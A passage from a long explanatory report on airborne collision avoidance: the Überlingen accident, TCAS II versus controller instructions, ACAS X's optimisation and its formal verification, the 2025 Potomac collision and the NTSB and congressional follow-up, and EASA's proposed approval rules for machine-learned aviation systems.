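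| 21:35:05 | Pilot pushes forward again; the descent exceeds 2,000 feet per minute | | |
| 21:35:10 | | "Increase descent" advisory | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Controller does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | "Increase climb" advisory; copilot points it out again | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The controller's first instruction came 43 seconds before the collision and took him nearly eight seconds to say. By the time he finished, the Tupolev's pilot was already pushing the control column forward, so the "climb" advisory required the crew to reverse a manoeuvre they had just begun. A copilot with no official function on that flight objected, but the instructor, who in the BFU's opinion was the pilot in command, overruled him. The pilot pulled on the column at 21:35:02, possibly in a moment of doubt, but the controller repeated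 his instruction a second later.

The controller then added that the other traffic was at the Tupolev's two o'clock position, ahead and to the right, when it was actually on the left. He did not know that either crew had received a resolution advisory, because the equipment for sending advisories to the ground automatically was not yet in use, the Tupolev's crew did not report theirs, and he missed the Boeing's report. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, he was by then busy with the Airbus again.

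The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction to descend while the Boeing crew followed a TCAS advisory to descend. The controller's instruction would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by impact, slightly more than the normal vertical separation at that altitude, although he gave the instruction too late to ensure the prescribed separation throughout. Eurocontrol's specialists simulated the encounter and found that the two aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS advisories accurately.

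### What the manuals required

Both crews could find support for their decisions in their manuals. The Tupolev's manual said the most important ways to avoid a collision were to look outside and to carry out controllers' instructions correctly, and it described TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator based its manual on an FAA circular, which the investigators considered clear about how to respond to an advisory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* noted that the Boeing's pilots, who obeyed their advisory and reported it, were the only party the investigators did not criticise.

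International documents were unclear about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two disagreed. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, stated in an attachment to one set of standards that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. But its operating procedures described the system's indications as an aid and left the pilot in command "full authority" to choose a course of action. Its rules for controllers forbade them to interfere with an aircraft following an advisory, but only once the pilot had reported it. The manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, but said pilots must follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance unless they invoked emergency authority.

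One document, a 1998 leaflet on pilot training from the Joint Aviation Authorities, a European regulators' body, explicitly advised pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. Someone who read all these texts at a desk would probably have reached the same conclusion, or at least decided never to do the opposite of an advisory. A crew with 36 seconds left could not compare them, and the Tupolev crew's manual favoured following the controller.

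Before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided over Japan, on 31 January 2001, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The FAA treats the two cases together because in both, pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the advisory.

On 1 October 2002, three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advisories. ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003 to give the advisory priority over a conflicting instruction from a controller. The investigators apparently thought more was needed, as Johnson lists further recommendations from May 2004. These asked ICAO to clarify how pilots should respond and to make practice consistent among users, and called for new wording in the manufacturer's guide.

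### The case for obeying the advisory

The best argument for the rule is coordination. A pilot who receives "climb" can expect that the other aircraft, if it has TCAS II, has an advisory not to climb. A controller coordinating two aircraft has to speak to them one after the other and hope that both hear and comply. At Überlingen the controller spoke only to the Tupolev. It matters more that both crews follow the same plan than whether the machine's plan is better than the controller's, and a fixed rule lets them follow the same one without discussing it.

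The advisory is also based on more recent information than the controller has. TCAS II recalculates the time to closest approach every second, while the Zurich radar display updated every 12 seconds. If an advisory came 35 seconds before closest approach, a controller would see about three updates in that time. According to the FAA, most controllers cannot know about an advisory unless a pilot reports it. A controller who doesn't know about it can easily issue an instruction that contradicts it, as happened in Zurich.

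Controllers have information that TCAS II lacks. The system cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it does not account for a controller's plans for the surrounding traffic. Pilots who overreact to an advisory can also come too close to a third aircraft. These are mostly reasons to keep the manoeuvre small and return to the clearance promptly. They only weakly support letting a controller's instruction override the advisory in the last half-minute, when the known danger of collision is much greater than the possible danger from other traffic.

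According to the FAA, pilots should follow a TCAS advisory unless doing so would endanger the flight or they can definitely see the other aircraft and be sure of staying clear of it. Warnings about the ground and about sudden wind changes take precedence over TCAS alerts. A crew that doesn't respond to an advisory becomes responsible for separation, but it still must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, controllers must not issue contrary instructions, and they are not responsible for that aircraft's standard separation until the encounter is over.

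The exception for pilots who can see the other aircraft is the most doubtful of these. Twenty seconds before the advisory, the Tupolev's commander announced that he had the traffic in sight. Later the navigator said it was going to pass beneath them. The crew were looking at the right part of the sky on a clear night, but they misjudged where the other aircraft was going.

The rule is unusual in human oversight because it deliberately discourages pilots from overriding the system, even though they are physically able to. The FAA insists that TCAS does not diminish pilots' authority. But a crew that manoeuvres against its advisory also undoes the effect of the other crew's compliance, and the people on the other aircraft have no say in that decision.

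### Changing the logic for crews that do not comply

Version 7.0 could already reverse an advisory, for example from "climb" to "descend", if the situation changed. It sometimes failed to do so when one crew did not comply and both aircraft climbed or descended together. The SKYbrary article *TCAS II version 7.1* explains that this could happen if the converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. In that position, the Boeing's crew received an instruction to descend faster and the Tupolev's crew one to climb faster, while both aircraft were descending.

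Engineers had developed a correction before the accident. When Eurocontrol's specialists reran the encounter with it, the system reversed the advisories, directing the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev, which was already descending, to descend. The aircraft passed with enough separation provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed the new advisory. This is a sensible way to design a system that people may disobey, although it still depends on one crew cooperating, and the logic allows only one such reversal in a coordinated encounter.

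The correction took a long time to reach aircraft. The standard for Version 7.1, which contains the new reversal logic, came out in June 2008, and the FAA expected the first units to be in operation by 2010 or 2011. The revision history in EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) shows that the guide treated Version 7.0 as obsolete by December 2017. Europe now requires Version 7.1. A successor, ACAS X, calculates its advice by optimisation.

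### How often pilots comply

The rule works only if pilots follow it, and the evidence on whether they do is not very precise. Early studies of radar and flight-recorder data found that some pilots ignored advisories, reacted late or went the wrong way. Compliance also varied with the type of advisory. Before Version 7.0, according to the FAA, pilots did not follow most of the initial advisories that required them to reverse a climb or descent. The designers responded by making such advisories less frequent. When two aircraft are converging vertically but are still well apart, the system now starts by advising the pilots to limit their vertical speed, which is consistent with what they probably intend to do anyway.

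Pilots also responded wrongly to another advisory, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", but they may well have been trying to comply. The advisory always meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent, yet monitoring in Europe found many cases in which pilots increased it. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off", which is much harder to misunderstand.

The FAA's booklet reports that better logic and training have greatly reduced these problems, and that most remaining failures to respond occur when pilots can see the other aircraft or are on parallel approaches in good visibility. These findings are encouraging but don't include a compliance rate, which would require a count of all advisories, including those nobody reports. In 2008 the FAA began a programme to collect such data automatically, with receivers planned for twenty sites in the United States.

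Pilots have continued, at least occasionally, to follow the controller instead of TCAS. Squawk7777 (2013), a poster on a pilots' forum, reproduced a news summary of a Swiss investigation into a near-collision close to Bern in June 2011. A controller's clearance had put two aircraft on converging paths. One crew first followed its TCAS advisories, then went back to the controller's instructions, and the aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

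## ACAS X: collision advice computed by optimisation, and how it was checked

TCAS II assumes that pilots respond in a fixed way, which they don't always do. Its intended successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), allows for a wide range of responses, some more likely than others. A computer works out the best advice for every situation before takeoff, and the system looks it up in flight. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the method. All three worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, which had also helped to develop TCAS.

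There were other reasons to replace the old rules. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) call the TCAS logic difficult to modify. The logic contains many special rules and settings that compensate for sensor errors and varied pilot responses. TCAS also raises many unnecessary alarms. In more than four years of American monitoring data, 51% of resolution advisories came from aircraft flying 500 feet apart vertically in good visibility, which is normal and safe. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected TCAS to alert pilots too often to be useful once satellite navigation let aircraft fly closer together.

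### The encounter as a decision problem

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken.

The present situation is called the state. For vertical advice, five numbers cover its essentials: the aircraft's altitude relative to the other one, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the advisory already in force, if any. The current advisory is included because the optimisation also penalises changing it. The designers divide these quantities into steps, which gives a grid of up to 10 million states. In each state, the possible actions are the advisories and "no advisory".

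The designers then supply probabilities for where the two aircraft may be a moment later, given that pilots may respond late, weakly or not at all. They also assign a very high penalty to a near mid-air collision (usually defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). An advisory has a small penalty, with extra penalties for reversing its direction or demanding a faster climb or descent.

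The best action is the one with the lowest expected total cost, which the Bellman equation defines:

J_k(s) = min_a [ c(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × J_(k−1)(s′) ]

The number of time steps left before the closest approach is k, and s is the rest of the state. J_k(s) is the lowest expected total cost from that point on. The action is a, and min_a means choosing the action that makes the bracket smallest. The immediate cost of the action is c(s, a), and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to the next state s′. J_(k−1)(s′) is the lowest expected cost from s′, with one step fewer to go, and Σ_s′ adds up these costs over all possible next states, each weighted by its probability.

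The equation defines each cost through later costs, so the computer starts at the end. With no steps left, J_0 is the collision cost if the aircraft are at the same altitude and zero otherwise. The computer uses these values to calculate the cost of every state one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on. This procedure, called dynamic programming, accounts for every possible course of the encounter without listing them. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that there are more possible courses than particles in the universe, yet an ordinary 2012 desktop computer finished the calculation in about ten minutes. The resulting table took up about 300 megabytes.

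### One state and two advisories

A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Altitude is divided into blocks of 250 feet and time into steps of 10 seconds. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 1. After a "climb" advisory, the aircraft rises one block with probability 0.8, rises two with probability 0.1, and stays where it is with probability 0.1 because the pilot has not responded. "Descend" works the same way downwards. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays level with probability 0.6 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.2 each.

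With 10 seconds left and both aircraft at the same altitude, the best choice is to climb or descend. Either carries a penalty of 1, and the remaining 10% chance of collision adds 100, for a total of 101. An aircraft one block above the other should climb, for a penalty of 1, and an aircraft two blocks above needs no advisory, so its penalty is 0. The same penalties apply below the other aircraft, with descending in place of climbing.

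Now take the state with 20 seconds left and the aircraft 250 feet (one block) above the other.

| Action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 1 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 | 1.1 |
| Descend | 1 + 0.8 × 101 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 | 82 |
| No advisory | 0.2 × 101 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | 20.8 |

The entry in the table is "climb". When the aircraft is 500 feet above the other, the best choice is to wait. Issuing no advisory has an expected cost of 0.2, because the system can still issue "climb" ten seconds later if the aircraft drifts down, while an immediate "climb" has a cost of 1.

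The system's advice depends heavily on a few penalties that people choose, which set the trade-off between safety and needless alarms. If the penalty for an advisory were 100 instead of 1, the system would wait even at 250 feet, because the expected penalty would be 100 for waiting and 110 for climbing.

Every second in flight, ACAS X uses the latest sensor measurements to estimate a set of possible states, each with a probability. In the example, it might put a 70% chance on being 250 feet above the other aircraft and 30% on being level with it. "Climb" and "descend" both have a cost of 11.9 from the level position. Weighting each action's costs by the probabilities of the two states gives about 4.3 for climbing and 61 for descending.

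### Advice that surprised the experts

The computed table sometimes contains advice that nobody would have written as a hand-made rule. In a simplified version that Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted, the system delays its advisory when two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude. This surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. The delay lets the system detect which aircraft ends up higher, so that it doesn't commit to a direction it may have to reverse. In another case, the system advises an aircraft climbing from below the other to keep climbing, because it no longer has time to level off and pass underneath.

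Nobody can review millions of table entries one at a time, so ACAS X loses the main advantage of hand-written rules. But engineers can still explain a strange entry using the costs and probabilities behind it, which is not possible with the weights of a learned model. Manufacturers can also receive a new table without changing code. Correcting one bad entry is harder, because doing it properly means changing a cost or a probability, which can alter the advice in situations nobody was thinking about. The designers therefore have to retest the whole system after each change.

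The pilot's role stays the same, and the airliner version coordinates with other aircraft as TCAS II does. The important human judgements now come earlier, when the design team decides how bad a needless alarm is compared with a collision.

Lincoln Laboratory's family of successors to TCAS includes ACAS Xa for airliners, Xu for large drones and Xr for helicopters. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, describes them as using machine learning. That describes the table only loosely, because the probabilities draw on recorded flights but the advice comes from the optimisation, not from examples of good advice.

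### Simulated encounters

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested the logic on four kinds of encounter. They replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They also generated artificial encounters from a statistical model of American airspace, simulated specific procedures such as approaches to parallel runways, and reused unlikely but difficult cases from TCAS testing.

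Overall, ACAS X performed better than TCAS, raising 40% fewer alerts and reducing the risk of collision by nearly half. The "risk ratio" is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen without either system, about 90 would happen with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X. The paper gives the improvement as 47% in one sentence and 54% in another. The two ratios give a reduction of 46%, and the 54% looks like the share of the TCAS risk that remained.

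| Type of encounter | TCAS advisories | ACAS X advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft intentionally 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft intentionally 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

The new system was worse on parallel approaches because the designers had not included them in the model used for the optimisation. The table is optimal for the airspace the designers described, but it can perform worse than old rules of thumb in situations they left out.

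Two features of the tests probably made ACAS X look slightly better than it is. The recorded encounters were ones in which TCAS had issued an alert, so replaying them could show which alerts ACAS X avoided, but not whether it would issue new ones where TCAS had issued none. The statistical model helps to fill this gap. The team also adjusted the logic over six rounds of testing on all four sets, and a system tends to do better on encounters it was tuned on than on new ones. This can't easily explain a reduction of nearly half, but the exact percentage is less certain than the fact that there was a reduction.

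Simulation can estimate a system's failure rate, which matters most to passengers, but it can't rule out a failure in an encounter that nobody simulated.

### Proving that an advisory is safe

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to try to rule out such failures. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015) applied it to ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. A "hybrid system" combines separate decisions, such as issuing an advisory, with continuous motion. They worked out the positions in which an advisory is safe, then compared these with the advice in the table.

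*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), a recent paper on reusing proofs of this kind, gives the form of the main theorem. In slightly simplified notation it is:

(init ∧ L) → [ ((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)* ] nocol

L is the condition that the current advisory will keep the aircraft safe without a further advisory. The part before the arrow requires that L holds at the start, along with some simple conditions (init), such as certain constants not being negative. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of the following". In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test ?L, or does nothing ("skip"). The pilot's response then sets the aircraft's acceleration (acc), and both aircraft move. The star means that the cycle can repeat any number of times. If the conditions before the arrow hold, the theorem guarantees that there is no collision (nocol)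 after any number of cycles.

The theorem covers infinitely many encounters, which no simulation could do, but it applies only under the model's assumptions, including one about how quickly the pilot reacts. It also assumes that every new advisory passes the test. The real table has to be checked separately against that condition, and Jeannin and colleagues found cases where the version of ACAS X they examined gave advice that conflicted with their theorem.

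Such a counterexample shows that following one advisory might not be enough to prevent a collision, which is a good reason to investigate the entry. It doesn't prove that the aircraft would collide, because ACAS X updates its advice every second and a later advisory might still keep them apart. Jeannin and colleagues therefore extended their analysis to later advisories.

The original proofs also restricted what the other aircraft could do. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions. This is closer to what happened at Überlingen, where one crew did the opposite of what its system advised.

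*Refactoring-as-Propositions* shows how to carry the safety result over from one form of the condition L to the other without repeating the whole proof. The implicit form, used in the original proof, considers all future times and positions. The explicit form describes the safe region directly, which makes it easier to check by computer. NYNEX's experts had no such method when new thresholds in MAX cast doubt on their earlier approval of its rules. The method makes existing proofs easier to maintain, but it adds no new evidence about how ACAS X behaves in the air.

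### Neural networks for drones

ACAS Xu gives a drone steering advice, so it has to consider horizontal movement as well, and its table is much larger. Engineers compressed the table by training neural networks to reproduce its values. A network uses far less memory, but it only approximates the table, and its output may be wrong between the points its trainers checked.

Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, can check a network for every input in a given range. Its name refers to the ReLU, a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the sign of every unit's input is known, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But a network with 300 units has 2 to the power of 300 possible combinations of signs, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex leaves each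 sign undecided for as long as possible and splits the problem into two cases only when it has to.

The user states a property, for example that the network never advises a sharp left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left. Reluplex then searches for an input that breaks it. Any such input is an exact counterexample, and if Reluplex completes the search without finding one, the property holds for every input in the range. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) cites ACAS Xu as an example of this kind of verification, which checked that regions of the same advice were uniform and contained no inconsistent alerts. It adds that engineers must show that the formal model's assumptions and simplifications are valid.

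A proof of this kind covers the network's output at a single moment, so an output can satisfy every property on the list and still be part of a sequence of advice that ends in a collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore included the movement of the aircraft. Starting from a set of possible positions, the method finds all the advice the networks could give there and all the positions that could follow, then repeats the process. Where exact calculation is too difficult, it overestimates the set of positions. If the enlarged set never includes a near mid-air collision, the real aircraft will avoid one too, as long as they move within the limits of the model.

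The researchers verified the safety of two open-source versions of ACAS X, one with vertical and one with horizontal advice. They built these versions themselves because parts of the real ACAS X were still in development and not public. The paper shows that such a proof is feasible for a realistic system, but someone would have to repeat it for an actual drone, using that drone's networks.

### The collision near Washington

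On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the helicopter's crew of three died. The jet, a CRJ700, had TCAS II. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the system worked as designed.

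Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the jet was approaching in darkness and had accepted a late change of runway. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet. They replied that they had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. But five aircraft were approaching from the south, and the investigators concluded that the crew were unaware of the coming collision. The controller later told them to pass behind the jet, but the words did not get through because someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone button at that moment.

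TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact. The advisory didn't include the helicopter's location, and the crew were busy with the landing. They noticed the helicopter about one second before the collision, at 278 feet. TCAS issued no resolution advisory because TCAS II suppresses them below 900 feet above the ground while an aircraft is descending. The investigators thought the crew would probably have followed one, as the airline had trained them to.

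The limit exists because aircraft often pass close to each other near airports without danger, and TCAS II can't distinguish these cases from dangerous ones well enough. Homendy reports that aeroplanes and helicopters near this airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. The limit was meant to avoid needless warnings, which were also a problem with the controller's own warning system. Staff at the airport heard its warnings often, and research cited by the investigators estimated that 81–87% of such warnings to controllers are needless. The system also sounded a warning before the collision, and the controller responded about six seconds later.

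The NTSB simulated what other equipment would have done.

| Equipment | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| A system that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions and speaks the location of traffic, on the jet | Alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with its present altitude limits | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier than from TCAS II, but no resolution advisory |
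| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near mid-air collision more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter | Risk of a near mid-air collision more than 50% lower |

The better calculation in ACAS Xa would therefore have made little difference on its own. The altitude limit mattered more, and ACAS Xa has the same limit as TCAS II. If ACAS X can distinguish dangerous encounters from harmless ones more reliably, designers may be able to lower the limit without giving pilots too many needless advisories during landing.

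Whether they can do so safely is not yet known. The 90% figure comes from the circumstances of one accident and assumes that the crew would have acted on the advisory. It doesn't measure how many needless advisories a 300-foot limit would cause on ordinary approaches, where an abrupt climb or an abandoned landing also has risks. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued more advisories than TCAS on parallel approaches but half as many in the crowded airspace around New York. The NTSB asked the FAA to study a lower limit and to require it only if the study finds it safe.

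### Recommendations, bills and aircraft

NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft of the types that must already carry TCAS, and to have existing ones refitted with it. It also asked for traffic advisories to include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, and for helicopters in the busiest controlled airspace to carry ACAS Xr once its technical standard is ready.

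Another recommendation concerns ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position ("ADS-B Out") and can receive other aircraft's broadcasts ("ADS-B In"). American rules require most aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast, but not to receive. The NTSB wants both to be required, and has recommended ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The Army helicopter was not broadcasting on the night of the accident, but the investigators concluded that this did not contribute to the collision, because the jet had no equipment to receive the broadcasts and the controller could see the helicopter on radar.

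The NTSB can't compel the FAA to act, so much depends on Congress. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* reports that the Pentagon withdrew its support the day before the House voted in February 2026. AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* reports a vote of 264 to 133, one short of the two-thirds required under a fast-track procedure.

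The House preferred its own, broader ALERT Act. The NTSB criticised an early version because it left the requirements for ACAS Xa to a committee and did not implement the recommendation on ADS-B In. AVweb's *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week* describes an amended version that directs the FAA to write rules for newer systems such as ACAS Xa and prepares for the use of ACAS Xr on civilian helicopters. Homendy said this version addressed the board's 50 recommendations. The main pilots' union still objected that it did not require ADS-B In, although AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* lists such a requirement. The House passed the bill by 396 to 10 in April 2026.

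In November 2026, leading members of both chambers of Congress agreed in principle to require ADS-B In. AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* reported that they had no text yet and no agreement on military aircraft. By December they had not settled the military provisions, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The Army had by then postponed its plan to resume training flights near DCA.

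American airlines can meet their obligations with TCAS II until a new law or FAA rule takes effect. ACAS Xa is already an international standard, but ACAS Xr was not yet on sale when the NTSB finished its investigation. Even ACAS Xa, under the present standard, would give no resolution advisories at the height where the two aircraft collided over the Potomac.

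## Europe's proposed rules for approving learned systems in aviation

Aviation authorities approve conventional software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check the code. TCAS II, for example, must not issue resolution advisories close to the ground. An engineer can point to the lines of code that apply this limit and to a test that flies a simulated aircraft across it.

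Most of what a learned model does cannot be traced to specific lines of code. A neural network's ability to recognise wet runways, for example, comes from its training images and the fitting procedure. The network can learn the wrong thing even if the code that runs it has no faults. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) concludes that the existing requirements-based framework is unsuitable for certifying such systems.

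The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made two proposals. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, contains draft specifications for systems that learn from data and assist people or work alongside them. The proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, also covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI, and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026).

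Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from the agency, lists inference engines and expert systems under symbolic AI, which includes some of the older technology in this field. A system built like MAX, with its rules in a separate knowledge base, could therefore need the new kind of approval if used in aviation.

### Four levels of authority

EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels of AI based on how the system and its human user share the work. Waller lists typical tools but does not assign them to levels, so the levels given for the examples below are only illustrative. The subject of the Level 0 example comes from *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026).

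| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A model records estimates of a helicopter's weight for later study |
| 1 | Helps a person to perceive, analyse or decide | A camera system outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system resolves conflicts between aircraft and sends out the instructions, while a controller watches and can intervene |
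| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A delivery drone checks the pad for obstacles and decides to land |

The same network could be classified at different levels depending on its use. If the runway detector steered the aircraft as well as drawing an outline, it would move up to Level 2 or 3.

The levels measure a system's formal authority, which can differ from its influence. A learned system that issued instructions like those of TCAS II would apparently count as Level 1 because the pilot flies the manoeuvre, even though pilots must nearly always obey. EASA partly makes up for this by also considering how much harm a failure could do. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the NPA with comments from EASA, pilots and training companies, the agency says that the assurance requirements are adjusted for this safety impact, as they are for conventional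 systems.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems or for Level 3 systems that people can override. He says it expects none before 2050 for Level 3 systems that people cannot override.

### A runway detector, from its purpose to its data

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a Level 1 aid (the aid and its figures are invented). A camera in the aircraft's nose feeds a neural network, which outlines the runway on the pilot's display.

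The manufacturer begins by stating the aid's intended function, which is to help pilots find the runway in daylight, from three nautical miles out down to a height of 200 feet. In the application, it also states what the aid is not for, such as deciding whether the aircraft may land. EASA advises authorities to ask for the function and its limits before they discuss a detailed route to approval.

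The operational design domain then has to cover every condition that changes the camera image enough to matter. Eight might be enough: distance, approach angle, position of the sun, visibility, rain, runway width, runway surface and dirt on the lens. EASA wants evidence that this domain has no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, or "hypercubes", and assessing the amount of data and the model's stability in each.

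If the manufacturer divides each of the eight conditions into only five ranges, there are 5 to the power of 8, or 390,625, boxes. Ten approaches in each would total nearly four million. The manufacturer can leave out combinations that cannot occur if it gives a good reason. More seriously, a condition nobody thought of, such as fresh black repairs across a pale runway, has no box.

The training data must represent the same domain. EASA's proposals, as the agency describes them to Halldale, call for traceable data, quality checks and independence between the data sets used for training and testing. Independence is especially important with video, because one approach produces hundreds of nearly identical frames. If some are used for training and the rest for testing, the test can overstate the network's accuracy. The manufacturer should at least keep all the frames from an approach in the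 same set. It would be better to test the aid at airports that don't appear in the training data, because the network might otherwise be relying on a familiar landmark, such as a car park beside the runway.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls the evidence about how a model learned "learning assurance". It corresponds to development assurance for conventional software, in which engineers write requirements, build to them and check the result.

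Engineers usually draw that process as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how EASA extends it into a W, with extra phases for training the model and verifying what it has learned. For the runway aid, the manufacturer would select the images, train the network and test it on its own computers. It would then install the network on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because a smaller processor may round numbers differently and change the output.

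The tests check two main properties. *Generalisation* means that the network performs well on images from its domain that were not in its training data. *Robustness* means that small disturbances, such as a raindrop on the lens or a slight blur, do not move the outline to the taxiway. EASA asks for measurable limits on the network's error on new images, and for stable behaviour throughout the domain, including in rare cases.

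Because no finite set of test images can cover every possible image, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* turns to mathematical proof of the kind that researchers used on ACAS Xu's networks. That method works poorly for networks that read camera images. The ACAS Xu networks take a few numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so an engineer can write down exactly which advice would be wrong, but nobody can write a formula for all the combinations of pixel values that show a runway.

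EASA's research project on Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) addressed practical methods and tools for generalisation and robustness, and for judging whether data are complete and representative. EASA calls these topics central to making AI assurance practicable. For example, the manufacturer of the runway aid can easily promise complete data for eight conditions, but it needs a practical way to prove that the data are complete.

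### Where the error bound falls short

Suppose the aid now completes 10,000 independent test approaches without outlining the wrong thing. If its true error rate per approach is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p) to the power of 10,000, which is below 5% when p is above about 3 in 10,000. The manufacturer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the aid is wrong on fewer than 3 approaches in 10,000.

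A limit of 3 failures per 10,000 approaches would be excellent for many products. For large aeroplanes, however, safety engineers conventionally use targets per flight hour that depend on the harm a failure could do. If each flight lasts two hours and ends with one approach, that limit equals 1.5 failures per 10,000 flight hours.

| Worst effect of a wrong outline | Target per flight hour | Failure-free test approaches needed for the same 95% confidence |
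|---|---|---|
| Major (for example, much more work for the crew) | 1 in 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Hazardous (for example, serious injuries to a few people) | 1 in 10 million | 15 million |
| Catastrophic (usually loss of the aircraft) | 1 in a billion | 1.5 billion |

The clean run misses the least demanding of these targets by a factor of 15 and the one for catastrophic failures by a factor of 150,000. More video from the same approaches would hardly help, because the frames are not independent.

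Engineers don't test conventional software for a billion hours either. They rely on development assurance, arguing that a sufficiently careful process leaves very few mistakes in the code. This argument is weaker for a learned model because fitting a model to examples normally leaves some error, so a network will misread some images even if its makers did everything right.

Simulation can help find the failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) tested a runway-detection network in a simulator, including in situations outside normal flight. To estimate how often the network would fail in use, the researchers needed to know how likely each situation was. They assumed approach angles clustered around three degrees and gave more weight to short distances, but noted that historical flight data would give more accurate estimates. They counted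 only missed runways as failures. For the invented aid, a missing outline is probably less serious than an outline around a taxiway, since the pilot can see that an outline is missing but could be misled by a wrong one.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses a second method, conformal prediction, to enlarge the box that a network draws around a runway so that it contains the runway with a guaranteed minimum probability. The method starts with images in which the runway's true position is known and measures how much each predicted box would have to grow to contain the runway. With 999 images and a 95% guarantee, each new box is enlarged by the 950th smallest of these measurements. A new runway will then lie inside its enlarged box with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the new image comes from the same mix of conditions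 as the original 999.

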